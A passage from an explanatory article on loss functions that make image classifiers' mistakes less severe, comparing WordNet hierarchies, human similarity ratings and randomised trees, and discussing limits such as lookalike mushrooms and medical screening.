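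For comparison, they trained one network with similarities from WordNet and another with Peterson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 labels, averaged by class. They also tested all the networks on a harder set of new photographs of the same ten classes. Other workers then rated how reasonable the networks' mistakes were on 60 of these photographs that every network had misclassified.

| Source of similarity | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy, new photographs (%) | Rating of mistakes (0–4) |
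|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 91.9 | 48.8 | 0.74 |
| Ratings of pairs of classes | 91.2 | 47.5 | 1.73 |
| WordNet | 86.0 | 44.9 | 1.74 |
| People's labels for photographs | 83.6 | 43.2 | 1.80 |

The direct ratings gave almost the same improvement as the two other sources, with a much smaller loss of accuracy. In the ImageNet experiment, which used only WordNet, the average rating rose from 1.46 to 2.90 while accuracy fell by about one point.

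These ratings probably overstate the overall gain, because the researchers chose photographs on which the networks' answers were far from the truth. Across all the CIFAR-100 photographs that a cross-entropy network and a WordNet-trained one both got wrong, the two gave the same answer on 69%. The WordNet-trained network's answer was closer to the truth on 18%, and the cross-entropy network's on 13%.

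The workers also judged how reasonable a mistake looked, which is different from how much harm it would do. Olmo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in Australia that encounters a kangaroo. Mistaking the kangaroo for a boy seems strange, but the car still stops, whereas mistaking it for a bottle could lead to a collision. In such cases they recommend collecting ratings for the particular task, since a general source such as WordNet has no information about which objects a car should brake for.

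Collecting ratings takes more work as the number of classes grows. Ten classes form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950, and ImageNet's 1,000 form 499,500, or twice as many if the direction of the mistake matters. A taxonomy is appealing largely because it fills in the whole table without these ratings. A practical compromise would be to start from the tree and ask experts to correct only the entries for mistakes that could cause serious harm.

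### When the tree conflicts with appearance

Rearranging a tree to match the costs, as with the mushrooms, can put lookalikes in distant branches. Bertinetto and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by randomising the hierarchies and retraining networks with HXE and soft labels. The retrained networks made much more severe mistakes, measured on the random tree, than networks trained and measured on the real one. The retrained networks still confused classes that look alike, which were now scattered around the tree.

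At several settings, however, top-1 error was lower with the random tree than with the real one. Bertinetto and colleagues speculated that a tree matching appearance keeps a network from picking up correlations that lower its error but generalise poorly. For HXE, the weighting may be a simpler explanation. With a real tree, HXE gives the least weight to separating close relatives, which are the classes that networks confuse most. With a random tree, most lookalikes are in different branches, so separating them gets more weight. In the earlier HXE example, where a husky photo gets 0.4 for beagle, the downward push on the beagle score rises from 0.15 to 0.24 if shuffling moves beagle out of husky's group.

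Karthik and colleagues also shuffled the classes, and warned that training on an unreliable tree can lead to more mistakes. For example, if the tree puts cats closer to people than to dogs, a network may learn worse features by trying to fit it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the lower error seen by Bertinetto and colleagues, who compared a random tree with a real one at the same setting, because ordinary cross-entropy can be more accurate than both.

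### What a higher cost cannot teach

These experiments are relevant to cases where two classes look alike and confusing them is dangerous. The random trees often put lookalikes far apart, so the losses heavily penalised confusing them, but the networks still confused them. Bertinetto and colleagues concluded that the data may limit how well their losses can enforce the relationships that an application needs.

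A penalty can't supply information that is missing from the photographs. Suppose 100 photographs show mushrooms from above, with the base of the stem hidden, and 30 of them are death caps that look just like the 70 edible ones. A network that labels them all edible makes 30 dangerous mistakes, while one that labels them all deadly wastes 70 good mushrooms. Raising the penalty for a missed death cap can move the network from "edible" to "deadly", but it can't reduce both kinds of mistake.

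A higher penalty could do more if the difference is visible but hard to learn. A small network might then use more of its features to separate the dangerous pair and fewer to make harmless distinctions. The gain is limited, though, because ordinary cross-entropy already corrects most strongly for the classes that a network confuses most.

The results are mixed on whether the medical loss makes a network better at recognising disease or only more likely to report it. On the skin images, fewer missed cases came with more false alarms, which a lower threshold alone would produce. On prostate tissue, ResNet-50 missed fewer cancers and was almost six points more accurate, so it may have learned better features. But accuracy there also depends on telling the grades of cancer apart, so false alarms may still have increased. Comparing the share of missed cancers at the same rate of false alarms would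 show whether the network had become better at recognising cancer.

When a photograph isn't enough to decide, someone has to look further, for instance by digging up the base of the mushroom or taking a biopsy. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates recommend their method only for selecting cases for an expert to check.
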